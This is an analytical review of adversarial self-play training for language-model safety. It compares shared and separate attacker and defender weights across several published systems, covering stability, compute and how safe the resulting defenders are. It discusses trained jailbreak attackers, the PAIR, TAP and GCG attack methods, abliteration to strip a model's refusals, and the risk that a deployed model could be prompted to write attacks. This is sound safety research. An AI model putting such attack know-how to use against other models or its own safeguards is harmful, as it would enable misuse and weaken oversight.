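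Even with separate weights, each role's update depends on the other's output. In the two-attack game, the defender's gradient is $2p - 1$, which depends only on how often the attacker chooses X. If the attacker uses X and Y equally often, the defender learns nothing, and if it favours X, the defender learns to guard X. The two players share no weights, so the circling comes entirely from this dependence.

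The same holds for language models, where prompts the attacker never writes contribute nothing directly to the defender's gradient. *Learning to Attack and Defend* trains its two models in separate phases, freezing one while the other learns, but a single attack score still links them because it enters their rewards with opposite signs. The paper compares this to a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces fake images and another learns to tell them from real ones.

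La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues prove that, under a standard smoothness assumption, a small enough defender step improves the defender's score against a fixed attacker. They add that this does not imply that training will converge or that the defender will be safe. In real training the attacker also updates, and the two may keep adjusting to each other, as $p$ and $q$ do.

The two roles' updates don't always work against each other. Wen and colleagues paired MAGIC attackers and defenders from different stages of training on 320 HarmBench prompts, a reasonable way to look for circling. The attacker improved at first, then the defender adapted, and the results levelled off. Wen and colleagues interpret this as an equilibrium, though they also say that the attacker had increasing difficulty finding better attacks. An attacker that had stopped finding better attacks would produce the same plateau,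 and the defender would get no practice against attacks the attacker never tried, even if the two had separate weights.

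## Which arrangement trains more stably, and what does it cost?

A plateau can hide a weak attacker, but other failures of self-play are easier to see. A role can produce degenerate output, such as one character repeated to the end of the answer. The attacker can stop attacking, either by refusing or by turning harmful seeds into harmless questions. One role can become so much stronger than the other that every round ends the same way, leaving neither much to learn from. The roles can cycle, as in the two-attack game, or the model can lose general abilities as it gets better at the game. Training is stable if it avoids these failures and gives similar results when repeated with a different random seed.

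Researchers have run into several of these failures with each arrangement. Most of the remedies they found would work with either.

### Separate averages for the two roles

Because a reward that is good for an attacker may be poor for a defender, Self-RedTeam normalises the rewards separately for each role. For role $P$, the multiplier on a text's gradient is

$$u_P = \frac{A_P - \operatorname{mean}(A_P)}{\operatorname{std}(A_P) + \epsilon}.$$

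Here $A_P$ is the reward minus the drift penalty, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The mean and standard deviation cover only that role's texts in the batch.

Take four harmful seeds, with every reward value set to 1. The defender refuses three attacks and falls for the fourth. Leaving out the drift penalty, the multipliers with separate and with pooled averages are:

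| Text | Reward | Separate averages | One pooled average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed attack (three of these) | 0 | −0.58 | −0.83 |
| Successful attack | 4 | +1.73 | +1.39 |
| Refusal (three of these) | 3 | +0.58 | +0.83 |
| Harmful answer | −1 | −1.73 | −1.39 |

Pooling gives less weight to the two unusual texts and more to the six ordinary ones. The difference is clearer if the defender refuses all four attacks. Every multiplier is then 0 with separate averages, because no attack did better than any other. A pooled average gives each attack −1 and each refusal +1, so the update makes the model less likely to write any of the four attacks.

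Over many rounds this push would average out, because subtracting a constant from all of a role's rewards doesn't change its expected gradient. But in a batch of ordinary size the push adds noise, and in a shared model the noise from one role also disturbs the other.

Liu and colleagues call separate normalisation critical for learning from opposite rewards in one model. That is plausible, but none of their ablations removes it, so we don't know how much it contributes. Two separate models get the same benefit automatically, since each computes its averages from its own texts.

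### Where the loss of general ability comes from

Self-RedTeam's clearest loss of general ability is on AlpacaEval 2, the test of instruction following. Sharing is a natural explanation, since the weights that answer users also learn to attack. But the win rates suggest another cause:

| Model | Original | Defender-only | Self-play | Self-play without hidden reasoning | Self-play with supervised fine-tuning |
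|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 21.10 | 13.30 | 14.31 | 19.12 | 21.16 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.43 | 22.86 | 20.73 | 31.70 | 34.93 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 36.91 | 22.51 | 20.99 | 37.73 | 38.09 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.74 | 21.88 | 17.68 | 23.33 | 21.41 |

For the Qwen models, training the defender alone lowered scores about as much as self-play did, while self-play without hidden reasoning lowered them little or not at all. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from learning to answer in the reasoning format. Llama is a partial exception, because it lost about 7 points with self-play and about 3 with defender-only training.

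Supervised fine-tuning recovers less of the loss on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows instructions such as a length limit. The 14-billion-parameter model followed all the instructions in 80.4% of prompts before training and 69.1% after self-play. Fine-tuning raised this only to 74.3%, while self-play without hidden reasoning kept it at 79.9%.

La Malfa and colleagues compared Self-RedTeam against training with separate adapters on five tests of reasoning and knowledge. At 3 billion parameters, average accuracy was 74.5% for the original model, 67.1% after Self-RedTeam and 73.8% after training with separate adapters. The gap between the two methods shrank to 2.9 points at 7 billion parameters, and at 14 billion Self-RedTeam was slightly ahead.

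They suggest that the small model suffered catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites old abilities. An adapter would probably limit forgetting even if both roles shared it, because the base model stays frozen. The comparison is therefore clearer evidence for adapters than for separate weights. The 14-billion-parameter figures may also contain a mistake, since the adapter-trained model has exactly the same score as the original on all five tests.

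When Paulus and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with Self-RedTeam's public code, its MMLU score fell from 69.3 to 64.8, while AdvGame's defender scored 69.1. In Liu and colleagues' own run of Self-RedTeam, the same model's score fell only from 68.0 to 67.6. Some of the larger loss may come from how Paulus and colleagues ran the code.

### When the attacker won't attack

The safety-trained Llama's refusals are a particular problem for AdvGame because it trains the attacker on preferences between pairs of rewrites. A refusal should fail the faithfulness check, so the preference between two refusals is random. If an attacker refused 99% of the time, only about 2% of pairs would contain at least one real attempt, and it would learn nothing about attacking from the rest. Paulus and colleagues avoided this by starting from the abliterated Llama.

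Liu and colleagues tried the same remedy with a shared model, which meant the defender also started without refusals. The abliterated Llama at first gave harmful answers to 99.1% of WildJailbreak's disguised harmful prompts, and self-play with supervised fine-tuning reduced this to 24.0%. But it still did worse than an ordinary Llama trained the same way on every safety and over-refusal measure they report. For example, it answered 80.6% of the harmless disguised prompts, compared with 93.6% for the ordinary Llama. The ordinary Llama's defender also improved a great deal despite early refusals to generate attacks, so such refusals do not necessarily make training fail.

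Removing a model's refusals makes it willing to attack but doesn't make it good at attacking. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, a Llama model that had been abliterated (had its refusals removed) without further training succeeded against GPT-4.1 on 14.1% of goals from AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. A Qwen2.5-7B attacker that kept its safety training and was then trained with reinforcement learning succeeded on 72.5%.

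Training can also overcome refusals directly, if the attacker gets credit for partial progress. The same researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B, a reasoning model whose attacks had never succeeded on these goals. They scored its private reasoning for commitment to the task and its prompts for faithfulness and coherence, even when an attack failed. The model stopped censoring itself after about ten training steps and eventually succeeded on 79.1% of goals. AdvGame's all-or-nothing check for faithfulness gives a refusing attacker no partial credit.

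### Averaging past models

Researchers who separate the weights still have to stop each model from overreacting to the other's latest move. AdvGame does this by keeping a running average of each model's weights and using the averaged models to write the training texts. After each step the average $\bar\theta$ moves slightly towards the newest weights $\theta$:

$$\bar\theta_{t+1} = 0.95\,\bar\theta_t + 0.05\,\theta_{t+1}.$$

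Paulus and colleagues call 0.95 the decay rate, which normally means the weight on the old average, though their printed equation applies it to the newest model. Under the usual meaning, if the trained weights change suddenly and stay changed, the average moves only 5% of the way to the new weights after one step and about 40% after ten. The opponent therefore faces a slowly changing player. Averaging weights resembles choosing among past defenders in the two-attack game, but a model with averaged weights needn't behave like a mixture of the old models.

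Without averaging, the share of WildJailbreak's disguised prompts that drew harmful answers from the Qwen defender rose from 8.5% to 49.5%. The share rose less, to 16.6%, when averaging was kept but the attacker was trained only to produce the right format. The researchers suggest that a model learning only from its latest outputs overfits to recent changes.

Weight averaging suits preference learning because DPO can use pairs of texts that a slightly different model wrote. GRPO is designed for text from the current model. The GRPO version of AdvGame had erratic reward curves, and its defender's validation reward declined. That version also had separate weights, so separate weights alone did not make training stable. A developer could also average the weights of a shared model in the same way.

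### Giving the attacker a head start

*Learning to Attack and Defend* reports much better results with GRPO. Its system, AdvGRPO, trains adapters on two Qwen2.5 models, a defender with 7 billion parameters and an attacker with 7 or 14 billion. Using the larger attacker requires separate models, because a shared model would make both roles the same size.

AdvGRPO's attacker earns one reward for how harmful and detailed the defender's answer is and another for the quality of its own prompt. If the system simply added them, the reward that varied more would dominate. It therefore uses decoupled normalisation, which converts each reward to a common scale before combining them. Suppose four attacks on the same goal earn these rewards:

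| Attack | Reward for the answer | Reward for the prompt | Multiplier if added first | Sum if normalised first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.9 | +0.87 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.0 | 0.1 | −1.12 | −2 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.9 | +1.12 | +2 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.87 | 0 |

If the system adds the rewards before normalising them, it reinforces attack 1, which was well written but made no progress, and discourages attack 4, which made some. If it normalises each reward first, progress counts as much as style. AdvGRPO then rescales the sums across the whole batch. Self-RedTeam normalises the two roles separately, and AdvGRPO normalises the rewards within a role separately, so a shared model could use both methods.

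The attacker also trains alone before co-training begins. When both roles start from untrained models, the defender dominates, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than inventing strong ones. Identical starting weights therefore don't keep the roles evenly matched.

The researchers tested these choices by removing them one at a time and training each version with three random seeds. The success rates below give the mean and the standard deviation across seeds:

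| Version | WildJailbreak, disguised harmful prompts | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 21.8% ± 5.4 | 4.9% ± 1.2 |
| Rewards added before normalising | 30.4% ± 14.9 | 5.9% ± 5.0 |
| Roles alternate every step instead of every ten | 22.9% ± 6.6 | 6.0% ± 1.8 |
| Attacker starts untrained | 32.1% ± 16.9 | 7.1% ± 1.5 |

Removing either decoupled normalisation or the head start roughly tripled the spread across seeds on WildJailbreak. Three seeds give only a rough estimate of spread, but a single run of either weaker version could easily give a result far from its average. The length of each role's turn hardly mattered.

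The AdvGRPO paper calls all the versions stable because they stayed helpful on harmless prompts throughout training. Paulus and colleagues used a somewhat different test, judging their own GRPO runs partly by how much the rewards fluctuated. AdvGRPO's rewards also fluctuated, before settling after about 500 steps in the run shown in its paper.

AdvGRPO also has rules against degenerate output. The attacker's prompt score drops to zero if its text contains code blocks, headings or numbered lists, because these usually mean the attacker has answered the harmful request itself. The defender gets no reward if more than 30% of the letters in its reply to an English request are non-Latin. Otherwise it could learn to evade the judge by switching languages.

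### The adapter collapse

La Malfa and colleagues report the most severe failure, which occurred with separate weights. They trained adapters of rank 16 and rank 32 for Qwen2.5-7B, where a higher rank means more trainable weights. After 50 steps, the rank-32 defender had a lower attack success rate than the original model on WildGuardTest's disguised prompts (0.217 compared with 0.279). By step 100, that rate had risen to 0.807. The rate on WildJailbreak reached 1.000, and the model complied with only 3.2% of XSTest's harmless prompts.

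This model had probably stopped producing sensible text, because a model that had only lost its refusals would readily answer harmless prompts. La Malfa and colleagues describe a typical collapse as a long run of exclamation marks. If that happened here, the success rates mostly measure how the scoring treats nonsense and aren't evidence that the model gave harmful instructions.

Model size alone doesn't explain the collapse, since rank-32 adapters worked at 3 and 14 billion parameters and a rank-16 adapter worked at 7 billion. According to the paper, larger models need careful tuning to avoid such failures. Its main results use the rank-16 run at 7 billion parameters, so they show how well the method performs when training succeeds but not how often that happens.

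The adapters also learned the output format unevenly. At 7 billion parameters, the adapter attacker marked off its reasoning as instructed in 19% of its attacks, compared with 99% for Self-RedTeam's attacker. At 14 billion, the figures were 25% and 100%. At 3 billion, however, the adapter attacker did better, with 71% against 9%.

Adapters can fail for reasons unrelated to separating the roles, such as too high a learning rate. To find out whether separation contributed to the collapse, researchers would have to train a single rank-32 adapter in both roles with the same settings.

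### Has anyone shown that sharing is more stable?

La Malfa and colleagues state in their abstract that sharing parameters improves stability and performance, and they present their frozen base model as a way to keep that stability. However, they compare finished models and don't measure stability. They report collapses only for adapters, but these are also the only models whose training settings they varied, so testing shared training as thoroughly might reveal failures there too.

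Four of the groups report some evidence about stability, but each compares its system with variants of the same design or with training one role alone:

| Source | Weights | Evidence about stability | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Shared | Training curves over three runs; spread of scores over eight checkpoints | Training one role alone |
| La Malfa and colleagues | Two adapters | Test scores at several ranks and steps, including a collapse | Other adapter settings |
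| Paulus and colleagues | Two full models | Reward curves and final scores | Other versions of AdvGame |
| *Learning to Attack and Defend* | Adapters on two models | Spread over three seeds; helpfulness during training | Versions with one component removed |

Liu and colleagues do have evidence that shared training can be dependable. With the abliterated Llama, scores varied less between checkpoints after self-play with supervised fine-tuning than after defender-only training with the same examples. They also moved from Llama to Qwen without changing the learning rate, the batch size or the weight on the drift penalty. They take this as a sign that fine-tuning the whole model is less brittle than adapter-based methods, but they were referring to two other defences, not self-play with one adapter per role.

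None of these four papers therefore tests whether sharing weights makes training more or less stable. A direct test would train shared and separate versions with the same algorithm, rewards and number of updates over many seeds, then count the collapses and compare the spread of results. The Safety Self-Play ablation in *Be Your Own Red Teamer* varied the sharing, but its lower success rates for one model don't measure how much results differ between runs.

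### Time, hardware and memory

In Liu and colleagues' timings, self-play without supervised fine-tuning took 44–48% longer than defender-only training, close to the 50% increase in training texts. For Llama 3.1 8B, the time rose from 1 hour 51 minutes to 2 hours 43 minutes. With fine-tuning, both methods took about three and a half hours on Llama, while self-play took about 15% longer on Qwen2.5-7B.

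All the groups that describe their hardware used Nvidia H200 chips, with 141 gigabytes of memory each in the two smaller setups:

| System | Model | What it trains | Chips | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam, with fine-tuning | Qwen2.5-7B | The whole model | 4 | 2 h 59 min |
| Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play, rank 16 | Qwen2.5-7B | Adapters, 1.1% of the model's size | 3 | About 2.3–2.5 h for 100 steps |
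| Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play, rank 32 | Qwen2.5-14B | Adapters, 1.8% of the model's size | 3 | About 5 h for 100 steps |
| AdvGame | Qwen2.5-7B or Llama 3.1 8B | Two full models | 16 | Up to 48 h or 1,000 steps |

An AdvGame run of the maximum length would use 768 chip-hours, about 64 times as many as Self-RedTeam's 12 on Qwen2.5-7B. Separate weights can explain only a small part of this difference. AdvGame also allows five times as many steps, generates four answers for every seed, uses a much larger judge, and reserves half its chips for generating text.

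Adapters save less time than their size suggests. Training Qwen2.5-7B with rank-16 adapters took 82–90 seconds per step on three chips, while Self-RedTeam took about 40 seconds per step on four, without fine-tuning. The two setups may process different amounts of text per step, but with adapters each word must still pass through the whole frozen model. Higher ranks also take longer, with rank 32 taking 110–115 seconds per step at 7 billion parameters.

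The main saving is in memory. La Malfa and colleagues describe the memory use of their adapters, which are 0.9–3.3% of the model's size, as up to a hundred times better. That is true of the number of trained weights but not of total memory, because the frozen model also takes up memory. In a common setup, a trained weight needs about 16 bytes for itself, its gradient and the optimiser's records, and a frozen weight needs 2, so training one full model with 7 billion weights takes about 112 gigabytes and training two takes 224. A frozen base with two small adapters takes less than 20 gigabytes, roughly a sixth as much as one full model. All three arrangements need more memory to generate text and run the judge.

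## Which arrangement produces the safer defender?

Most published comparisons favour separate weights. Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play, which trains two adapters, clearly beats Self-RedTeam, which shares weights, on a small model. AdvGame, which trains two full models, beats Self-RedTeam by a wide margin on medium-sized ones. But both systems differ from Self-RedTeam in several other ways that could explain their lead. At 14 billion parameters, the largest size in these comparisons, the shared model resists most attacks better. The results so far don't show that either arrangement is safer in itself.

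### Two adapters against one fully trained model

La Malfa and colleagues compared their adapters with Self-RedTeam at three model sizes, using a public set of safety tests from the research institute Ai2. All figures are percentages:

| Test | 3B shared | 3B separate | 7B shared | 7B separate | 14B shared | 14B separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Successful attacks (lower is better)* | | | | | | |
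| WildJailbreak, disguised | 88.5 | 72.1 | 72.6 | 75.6 | 66.1 | 70.6 |
| "Do anything now" prompts | 60.3 | 32.0 | 42.3 | 38.3 | 46.7 | 44.6 |
| HarmBench, disguised | 15.6 | 8.8 | 15.6 | 15.6 | 5.6 | 9.3 |
| WildGuardTest, disguised | 23.4 | 12.2 | 17.8 | 16.9 | 11.6 | 13.1 |
| WildGuardTest, plain | 5.6 | 1.9 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.2 |
| *Harmful prompts refused (higher is better)* | | | | | | |
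| XSTest | 65.5 | 68.0 | 92.5 | 91.5 | 77.5 | 77.0 |
| StrongREJECT | 55.9 | 66.9 | 37.1 | 64.4 | 70.1 | 74.8 |
| *Harmless prompts answered (higher is better)* | | | | | | |
| WildJailbreak, disguised | 100.0 | 98.4 | 99.2 | 98.8 | 99.6 | 100.0 |
| XSTest | 93.2 | 95.2 | 88.8 | 88.4 | 96.8 | 96.8 |

At 3 billion parameters, the separate adapters win all seven tests with harmful prompts. At 7 billion, each system wins three and they tie on HarmBench. At 14 billion, the shared model wins five of the seven.

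Over-refusal barely differs between the systems. XSTest has 250 harmless prompts, so the gap is five answers at 3 billion parameters and one at 7 billion. La Malfa and colleagues give separate scores for violence, toxicity and harassment, but judging by the percentages, each category has only about 20 to 40 prompts. At the two larger sizes, the systems differ by at most one prompt in each of these categories.

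The adapters' advantage in reasoning on the smaller models comes largely from one test. Self-RedTeam training lowered the 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, from 69.9% to 50.3%, a drop that makes up more than half of its total loss over five tests. With separate adapters, its CommonsenseQA accuracy was 70.0%. On grade-school mathematics, no model lost more than 2 points after Self-RedTeam training, which is within the noise for 300 questions.

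These results compare two adapters with a fully trained model, and La Malfa and colleagues did not train a single adapter in both roles. Their results at 3 billion parameters suggest how much the adapters themselves matter. With rank-16 adapters, 86.7% of WildJailbreak's attacks succeeded after 100 steps, close to the shared model's 88.5%. Doubling the rank to 32 lowered this to 72.1%, so most of the lead on this test depended on the size of the adapters. On HarmBench, the rank-16 adapters still did better than the shared model, with 11.3% of attacks succeeding compared with 15.6%.

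The shared model may catch up as models grow because larger ones have more room for two roles in one set of weights. Adapter size could also explain the trend. The adapters in the main results add 3.3% to the size of the 3-billion-parameter model, 1.1% to the 7-billion one and 1.8% to the 14-billion one, so the separate adapters may do best at 3 billion because they are largest there relative to the model.

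The choice of checkpoint may have helped the adapters too. La Malfa and colleagues tested three or four checkpoints at each size, and the one in the main results always has the lowest attack success rate on WildJailbreak. If they chose it by that score, the reported result is the best of several, which favors the adapters. Supervised fine-tuning could also have affected the comparison. Liu and colleagues include it in their main models, and it made their 14-billion-parameter defender easier to attack. La Malfa and colleagues describe no such step.

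The results from La Malfa and colleagues at 14 billion parameters don't support their conclusion that separating the roles is "crucial for effective adversarial training".

### The same baseline scores differently in different papers

Published scores for Self-RedTeam vary so much that the choice of paper can decide which system looks safer. These are the attack success rates for Qwen2.5-7B before and after Self-RedTeam training, in percent:

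| Test, disguised prompts | Liu and colleagues | La Malfa and colleagues | Paulus and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 86.4 → 48.9 | 89.7 → 72.6 | 69.6 → 41.1 |
| HarmBench | 27.8 → 16.1 | 23.4 → 15.6 | 31.6 → 16.8 |
| WildGuardTest | 30.3 → 17.9 | 27.9 → 17.8 | 38.6 → 22.0 |
| "Do anything now" | 39.0 → 22.2 | 61.3 → 42.3 | 36.3 → 36.3 |

The three papers report fairly similar gains from training on HarmBench and WildGuardTest. On WildJailbreak, Liu and colleagues and Paulus and colleagues both found that training cut successful attacks by about 40%, but La Malfa and colleagues found only a 19% cut. On the "do anything now" prompts, Paulus and colleagues found no improvement.

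Differences in scoring explain some of this. Paulus and colleagues replaced the usual judges with GPT-4o and used it to score whether each answer was harmful, not whether the model had refused. That is reasonable, since harm is what matters, but it also favors AdvGame, which trains its defender to deflect harmful requests instead of refusing them. A judge that scores refusals might count a safe deflection as a failure.

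La Malfa and colleagues do not explain why their WildJailbreak scores are much higher than the original ones. In training, Self-RedTeam's defender was instructed to reason privately. La Malfa and colleagues used Ai2's standard prompts for the safety tests, and these may lack that instruction. If Liu and colleagues included it in their tests, their model would have had an advantage. The two groups may also have tested different checkpoints.

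The discrepancy matters most at 3 billion parameters, where the separate adapters have their clearest win. Liu and colleagues report that Self-RedTeam cut successful WildJailbreak attacks by 38% at this size, while La Malfa and colleagues found a cut of 7%. If the larger cut had carried over to La Malfa and colleagues' tests, the shared model's attack success rate would have been about 59%, well below the adapters' 72.1%. The same adjustment would leave the adapters ahead on the other three tests in the table. The adapters therefore probably have a real lead at this size, though it may not extend to WildJailbreak.

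The two papers report different StrongREJECT results even for the model before self-play training. Qwen2.5-7B refused 92.0% of the benchmark's harmful prompts in Liu and colleagues' tests and 47.0% in La Malfa and colleagues'. Self-RedTeam raised the refusal rate to 97.9% in the first paper and lowered it to 37.1% in the second. The adapters' largest advantage at 7 billion parameters is on this benchmark, and it deserves little weight until someone explains the difference between the papers.

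### AdvGame has a larger lead and more differences

AdvGame's advantage is too large for scoring differences alone to explain. Paulus and colleagues tested their AdvGame defender and Liu and colleagues' published Self-RedTeam Qwen model under the same conditions. AdvGame's defender gave harmful answers to 8.5% of WildJailbreak's disguised prompts, compared with 41.1% for Self-RedTeam's. On HarmBench, the rates were 4.7% and 16.8%.

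They also used attack methods that adapt to the defender. In PAIR and TAP, a language model rewrites its prompt repeatedly after seeing the defender's replies. GCG instead uses the defender's weights to search for strings that break it, and these are often unreadable. The success rates, in percent, were:

| Attack method | Qwen, shared | Qwen, separate | Llama, shared | Llama, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
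| PAIR | 37.2 | 7.2 | 23.7 | 9.1 |
| TAP | 40.3 | 10.0 | 34.5 | 12.8 |
| GCG | 23.4 | 25.3 | 25.3 | 24.4 |

AdvGame did far better against readable attacks but no better against GCG, which is consistent with its training against an attacker that writes ordinary language. Separate weights did not produce a defence against attacks that neither system had trained on.

The Qwen defender's gain in safety came with little loss of helpfulness. It answered 94.4% of WildJailbreak's harmless disguised prompts, 4 percentage points less than Self-RedTeam's defender, and scored 61.3 to the latter's 52.2 on Arena-Hard, a test of general helpfulness.

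The Llama comparison is less one-sided. Attacks succeeded less often against AdvGame than against the shared-weight baseline on HarmBench (7.4% versus 14.9%) and WildJailbreak (6.4% versus 11.5%), but "do anything now" prompts succeeded more often (42.0% versus 32.3%). The baseline, a Self-RedTeam model that Paulus and colleagues trained themselves, also looks unusually unhelpful. It answered only 72.8% of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts, whereas Liu and colleagues report 93.6% for their own Self-RedTeam model.

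AdvGame's own ablations are the best guide to whether its lead comes from separate weights. Every version of AdvGame below has an attacker and a defender with no shared weights. The figures are attack success rates on Qwen2.5-7B, in percent:

| System | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | "Do anything now" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 31.6 | 69.6 | 36.3 |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8 | 41.1 | 36.3 |
| AdvGame | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 |
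| AdvGame, attacker learns only the format | 5.1 | 16.6 | 15.0 |
| AdvGame, judge scores answers one at a time | 14.1 | 30.8 | 20.7 |
| AdvGame, no weight averaging | 19.9 | 49.5 | 25.0 |
| AdvGame with GRPO | 14.9 | 22.3 | 31.7 |
| AdvGame with GRPO and weight averaging | 33.6 | 55.6 | 63.7 |

Separate weights are not enough to make a defender safer than a shared model. Among defenders trained with separate weights, the WildJailbreak rate ranges from 8.5% to 55.6%, and the rate for Self-RedTeam, which shares weights, falls within that range. Without weight averaging, AdvGame does worse than Self-RedTeam on two of the three tests. With the wrong combination of algorithm and averaging, it does worse than the untrained model on two.

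Most of AdvGame's lead over Self-RedTeam also doesn't depend on the attacker freely developing its own strategies, which is supposed to be the main benefit of separate weights. AdvGame leads by 32.6 points on WildJailbreak, and about three quarters of that lead (24.5 points) remains when its attacker learns only to produce the right format. These ablations don't rule out that separate weights help in another way, by stopping the defender's training from weakening the attacker.

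The GRPO version without weight averaging, which is the closest to Self-RedTeam, is only slightly better than it on HarmBench but much better on WildJailbreak. On Llama, it cut successful WildJailbreak attacks to 1.5% but answered just 45.6% of the harmless prompts. Judged only on attacks, this defender would rank far above Self-RedTeam's, but many users would find it worse.

LifelongSA, an earlier system that Paulus and colleagues include as a baseline, is another example of this, and it also trains its attacker and defender as separate models. Its Llama defender gave harmful answers to 0.1% of WildJailbreak's disguised prompts, compared with 6.4% for AdvGame, but it answered only 11.2% of the harmless ones, compared with 69.9% for AdvGame. The two systems use slightly different versions of Llama, but such a large difference in over-refusal probably comes from their training methods.

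AdvGame also had advantages unrelated to weight sharing. Paulus and colleagues tuned its settings extensively, gave it far more computing time and used a much larger judge during training. A shared model with the same advantages might close much of the gap.

### MAGIC, and a result in the other direction

MAGIC's defenders were also mostly safer than Self-RedTeam's in Wen and colleagues' tests. Here too, separate weights were one of several changes, which included preparing the attacker on worked examples and using a different judge, Qwen3Guard.

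The judge alone may account for some of the difference. When Liu and colleagues replaced WildGuard with Qwen3Guard in Self-RedTeam but kept one model in both roles, the attack success rate against Qwen2.5-7B fell from 48.9% to 44.1% on WildJailbreak and from 16.1% to 14.2% on HarmBench. A fair test of MAGIC would at least compare it with this version.

Safety Self-Play's ablation, by contrast, favours sharing, because one shared model outperformed two separate ones. Despite the doubts about how much training each version had, the ablation comes closer to isolating the effect of sharing than the comparisons that favour separation, because the researchers split a single-model system in two.

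The evidence therefore conflicts, and the larger effects come from the less controlled comparisons. For now, a developer choosing between these systems has good reason to prefer AdvGame's complete recipe to Self-RedTeam's if they have enough compute, but that doesn't establish whether the attacker and defender should share weights.

### An experiment that would isolate sharing

The simplest controlled experiment would start from one frozen base model and train three versions with the same code:

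| Version | Adapters | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | One rank-32 adapter for both roles | The single-model arrangement |
| Separate, same total | One rank-16 adapter per role | Trains as many weights in total as the shared version |
| Separate, same per role | One rank-32 adapter per role | Gives each role as many trained weights as the shared version |

The comparison needs two versions with separate adapters because no single version can match the shared adapter's size both in total and per role. If both versions beat the shared one, adapter size can't be the reason, but it might be if only the larger version does.

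Everything else should stay the same, including the seeds, instructions, rewards, judge, algorithm and learning rate. Every version should average each role's rewards separately, and differences in text length should not let one role dominate the shared adapter's updates.

The amount of training is harder to match, because after the same number of rounds the shared adapter has trained on twice as many texts as each separate one. Some of its advantage might come from transfer between roles, and some from the extra updates. Also running the separate versions for twice as many rounds would help distinguish these effects. If they catch up, transfer wasn't necessary to reach the shared adapter's performance.

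Researchers would also need many repetitions. Suppose the attack success rate has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ between runs, and the true difference between two versions is $\delta$. To detect that difference 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, each version needs about

$$n \approx \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

runs. With the 5.4-point standard deviation of AdvGRPO's full system on WildJailbreak, a 5-point difference takes about 18 runs per version. The 3-point difference that La Malfa and colleagues found at 7 billion parameters would take about 51, and they report one trained model for each arrangement. Their 16-point difference at 3 billion is much less likely to be chance, whatever its cause.

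This would take little compute. At the speed of their rank-16 runs with a 7-billion-parameter model, 18 runs of each of two versions would use roughly 260 chip-hours, about a third of the maximum for a single AdvGame run.

The researchers should choose which checkpoint to test before seeing any results. They should score it with a judge that played no part in training, and compare defenders with similar rates of over-refusal, because a defender can resist more attacks simply by refusing more requests. A positive result would apply only to adapters until someone repeated the experiment with models in which all the weights were trained.

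### Deploying a model that has trained as an attacker

A developer who deploys a shared model also deploys the attacker, which is why Paulus and colleagues object that such a model "will necessarily be unsafe when used as a Defender model".

"Necessarily" is too strong if it means the model will give ordinary users harmful answers. The instruction partly separates the roles, and Liu and colleagues' models became much safer on standard tests even though they had trained as attackers. But those tests use harmful requests and jailbreaks and don't include the attacker's instruction. Liu and colleagues have published that instruction with their code, and a user who supplied it might bring out behaviour that the tests never measured.

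One danger is that such a user could generate attacks on other models, a misuse that Liu and colleagues acknowledge. The severity depends on how well the attacks work. When La Malfa and colleagues used the shared 3- and 7-billion-parameter models as attackers, these attackers drew harmful answers from the untrained Qwen models for 18% and 9% of goals, respectively. A disguised request also does little harm until another model answers it.

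The attacker's instruction might also lead the model to write harmful material itself, and Self-RedTeam's rewards don't prevent this. If the seed is harmful, the attacker earns the faithfulness reward whenever the judge labels its text harmful, even if that text contains dangerous instructions as well as a request for them. This problem occurs in practice, which is why AdvGRPO penalises attacks that look like answers.

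However, a defender with separate weights may also be able to write attacks. AdvGame's Qwen defender started from a model that could, and Paulus and colleagues don't report whether the finished defender still does so under the attacker's instruction. If it does, then by their own argument it is unsafe too.

The objection is more persuasive for a model like Llama 3.1 8B, whose safety training taught it to refuse to write attacks. Self-play with shared weights rewards the model for writing them anyway. A separate defender never gets that reward, so its training puts no comparable pressure on it to stop refusing.

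Separate weights also let the developer release only the defender's model or adapter and withhold what the attacker learned. The attacker is still a dangerous tool that someone has to secure. Paulus and colleagues recommend keeping attacker models and their prompts in controlled settings for authorised testing.

The benefit of withholding the attacker depends on how the developer releases the defender. If users can download the defender's weights, they can train their own attacker adapter in a few hours. If they can reach the model only through a hosted service, the developer can try to block the instruction that makes it act as the attacker, even when the two roles share weights, though users may find other wordings that work.

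Neither La Malfa and colleagues nor Paulus and colleagues measure how much attacking ability training adds to the model that a developer would deploy. A fairly small experiment could measure this by giving the attacker's instruction and the same harmful goals to the untrained model, a shared model after self-play, and a defender trained with separate weights. Researchers would record how often each model complied, how often its text was dangerous in itself, and how often the attack worked on a fourth model. If the shared model attacked no better than the untrained one, sharing would have added little to the danger. If it attacked much better, and the separate defender refused, that would be good evidence for Paulus and colleagues' objection.

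## Can a weakness survive self-play because neither role ever finds it?

A self-consistent blind spot is a type of attack that the trained defender still handles badly because, during training, the attacker hardly ever tried it or the judge didn't notice when it worked. An attacker and a defender can look well matched while many such weaknesses remain. Paulus and colleagues found AdvGame's defender relatively robust against AdvGame's attacker, but they expected this because the defender had trained on that attacker's prompts. The result gives little evidence of how the defender would handle prompts the attacker didn't write.

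To make the definition precise, take one type of attack. Let $p$ be the chance that the attacker writes it in a given round, $f$ the chance that the defender then fails, and $j$ the chance that the judge labels the failure as harmful. Over $N$ rounds, the expected number of failures the defender can learn from is

$$N \cdot p \cdot f \cdot j.$$

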